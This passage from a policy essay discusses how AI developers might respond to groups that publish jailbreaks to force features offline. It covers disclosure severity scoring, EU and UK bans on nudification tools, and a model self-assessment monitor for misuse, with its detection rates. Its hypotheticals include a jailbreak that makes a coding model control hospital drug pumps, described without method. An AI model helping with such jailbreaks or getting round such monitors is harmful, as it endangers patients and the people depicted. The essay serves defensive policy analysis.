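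Organized attackers could raise some of the scores themselves. If a group that wants a model closed publishes its jailbreak, the discoverability score rises to the maximum, and if it adds a simple program that runs the attack, the ease of weaponization score rises too. Both steps increase the danger, so the developer can't ignore them. But publicity can't make a model more capable. A developer considering withdrawal should therefore give most weight to capability gain and to how bad the result would be, and treat a jailbreak's publicity mainly as a reason to act quickly.

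Who does the scoring also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. Gleave reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale gives both sides the same vocabulary, but it could restrain a developer that prefers a low score or an official who prefers a high one only if an outside assessor applied it.

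### When lawmakers ban the use

European Union legislators have already made this decision for AI nudification tools. Their ban took effect on December 2, 2026, under three new provisions of the EU's AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

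The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system in the EU for this purpose, or sell any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to "deployers," but the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people who use a system for purely personal reasons, so most individuals who make such pictures at home are left to national criminal law.

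Europe's requirement of reasonable safety measures matters most for general-purpose tools. A developer that does nothing to stop its image generator from undressing people breaks the law, even if it built the generator for other purposes. But a developer that takes reasonable care apparently doesn't break it just because a determined group gets past its safeguards. Grok in January roughly fits the first case, and Microsoft's Designer the second. Minnesota's penalty for each unlawful use, by contrast, gives even a careful developer a reason to switch off photo editing. The European rule is better suited to keeping honest uses available, though courts and regulators still have to work out what counts as reasonable.

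The British measures that Kendall announced in January target both users and tools. The offense of creating intimate images without consent lets the police pursue someone who misuses a general tool while everyone else keeps access to it. The planned ban covers only nudification apps, which have hardly any legitimate users.

Abuse helped bring about these laws, just as it prompts companies to withdraw features. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the European ban to the outrage over Grok. But it is much harder for attackers to bring about a law than to frighten a company into withdrawing a feature. The European Commission proposed the wider package of amendments in November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*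 describes members adding the nudification ban to their version the following spring. Negotiators agreed on it in May, and the package became law in July. To shut down one image tool this way, a group would have had to campaign for most of a year and persuade several institutions in public while the tool's defenders argued back.

A ban on a use also applies to every company that sells in the EU, so attackers can't single out the most nervous developer, and careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. The ban doesn't remove the underlying capability, so people can still edit photos, draw nudes or make satirical cartoons of politicians, as long as they don't make fake intimate pictures of someone without consent.

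The European ban targets the picture itself and the harm it does to the person in it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the law, as saying nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women." Whether a particular picture is illegal doesn't depend on whether crowds were angry, which is a reason to trust governments more than companies here, even though the heckler's veto rule exists to restrain governments.

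But laws are too slow to replace a company's own judgment. A developer can impose or lift a block in an afternoon, while the ban began to apply eleven months after Grok's worst week, and a badly written ban would take just as long to correct.

### How to withdraw without rewarding the attackers

A developer that has to act quickly can still choose what it withdraws. In the earlier model, no single probability of closing the whole image tool deterred both the illustrators who wanted the tool gone and the forum that wanted degrading pictures.

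Suppose the developer always responds by blocking only sexual or degrading pictures of real people. The illustrators hate AI art in general, so this block might be worth only 15 to them, half the cost of an attack. The forum loses everything it wanted. Neither group has a reason to attack, and the developer doesn't need to know which group it faces.

The block has to work. If it lets through half of the forum's requests, members still get 30 units of value, exactly as much as they put into an attack. A narrow block also fully rewards any group that wanted that feature removed. If a politician's supporters flood a tool with obscene cartoons of her because they want it to stop drawing her, blocking all pictures of her gives them what they wanted. The developer should then look for a rule that stops the obscene pictures but still allows ordinary caricatures.

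Later attackers can reuse a developer's public explanation for a withdrawal, as Cloudflare learned when governments quoted its own justifications back to it. A developer should therefore give a reason too specific to reuse against other capabilities. "The tool undressed identifiable people without their consent" would not help a campaign against political cartoons, but "we have listened to the concerns of our community" would support almost any campaign.

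An end date keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. The developer can't know when a repair will work, but it can promise to restore the feature on a set date unless it publishes a reason for extending the closure. Anthropic blocks some ordinary security work on Fable 5, such as testing a company's defenses by attacking them, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. That condition is sensible, but without a date users can't tell when, or whether, the block will end.

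Some legitimate users, such as a medical illustrator or a hospital's security team, could regain access through a verification program while the public block continues. Others may manage with a weaker substitute, as programmers do when Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8.

Enforcement should continue while the feature is closed, or the attackers will wait until it reopens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It notes whether the request could be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

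Because the assessment includes refusals, it records repeated attempts to use a blocked feature. But when misuse is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones, so investigators would have to start with the most urgent cases and shouldn't ban anyone on a flag alone. The figures also measure agreement with another AI system, which can misjudge what is harmful.

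### Hospital pumps and a soccer mascot

In a severe hypothetical case, forty people discover a jailbreak that gets a coding model to take over hospital drug pumps. No other available model can do this. The group publishes the method and announces that it will help anyone use it until the developer shuts the model down. Attackers have already interfered with pumps at two hospitals.

On Anthropic's scale, this jailbreak would score high for capability gain and discoverability. But if it worked only through one flaw in one brand of pump, it would score zero for breadth, and an assessor would have to raise the level to reflect the danger to patients.

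The developer should immediately block all requests to control medical devices, which would affect very few honest users. If people make 200 attempts a day and the block stops 95% of them, ten would still get through, and any of them could kill someone. In that case, the developer should take the model offline until it has a better block, even though the group demanded exactly this. It should keep an older model running, restore access first to the engineers repairing the pumps, and give the police everything it has on the forty people. The precedent is less dangerous than it looks, because another group would need to find an equally deadly jailbreak and risk long prison sentences.

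Reasonable people could still disagree about the timing. Some would shut the model down at the first credible report, before anyone had confirmed an attack, because a death is irreversible. Others would wait to see how well the block worked, because hospitals use the same model to defend themselves. They can't use the formula to settle this, because they disagree about p and C.

In the minor case, three hundred people who dislike AI art use an image tool to draw a soccer club's cartoon mascot in disgusting situations. They post the pictures, report each one, and demand that the developer stop its tool from drawing cartoon characters. The club is embarrassed and some parents are angry, but nobody is seriously hurt. The developer should keep the feature. It can suspend accounts that break its rules, and tighten its gore filter if it would have done so without the campaign. Giving in would take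 cartoons away from teachers, parents and small businesses, and would show the campaigners that their method works.

The case is harder if the group starts drawing the nineteen-year-old who wears the mascot costume. The pictures use her name and face and are cruel, though not sexual. Some people would want the tool to stop drawing any named private person, because she never sought attention and gains nothing from the tool. Others would object that this also blocks birthday cards and jokes about a bad landlord, and would prefer that the developer ban the group and block only pictures of her. The narrower response is better if it works within hours. But if she has to find and report each picture herself, the developer is leaving its work to her, and should block pictures of all named private people until it can protect her some other way.
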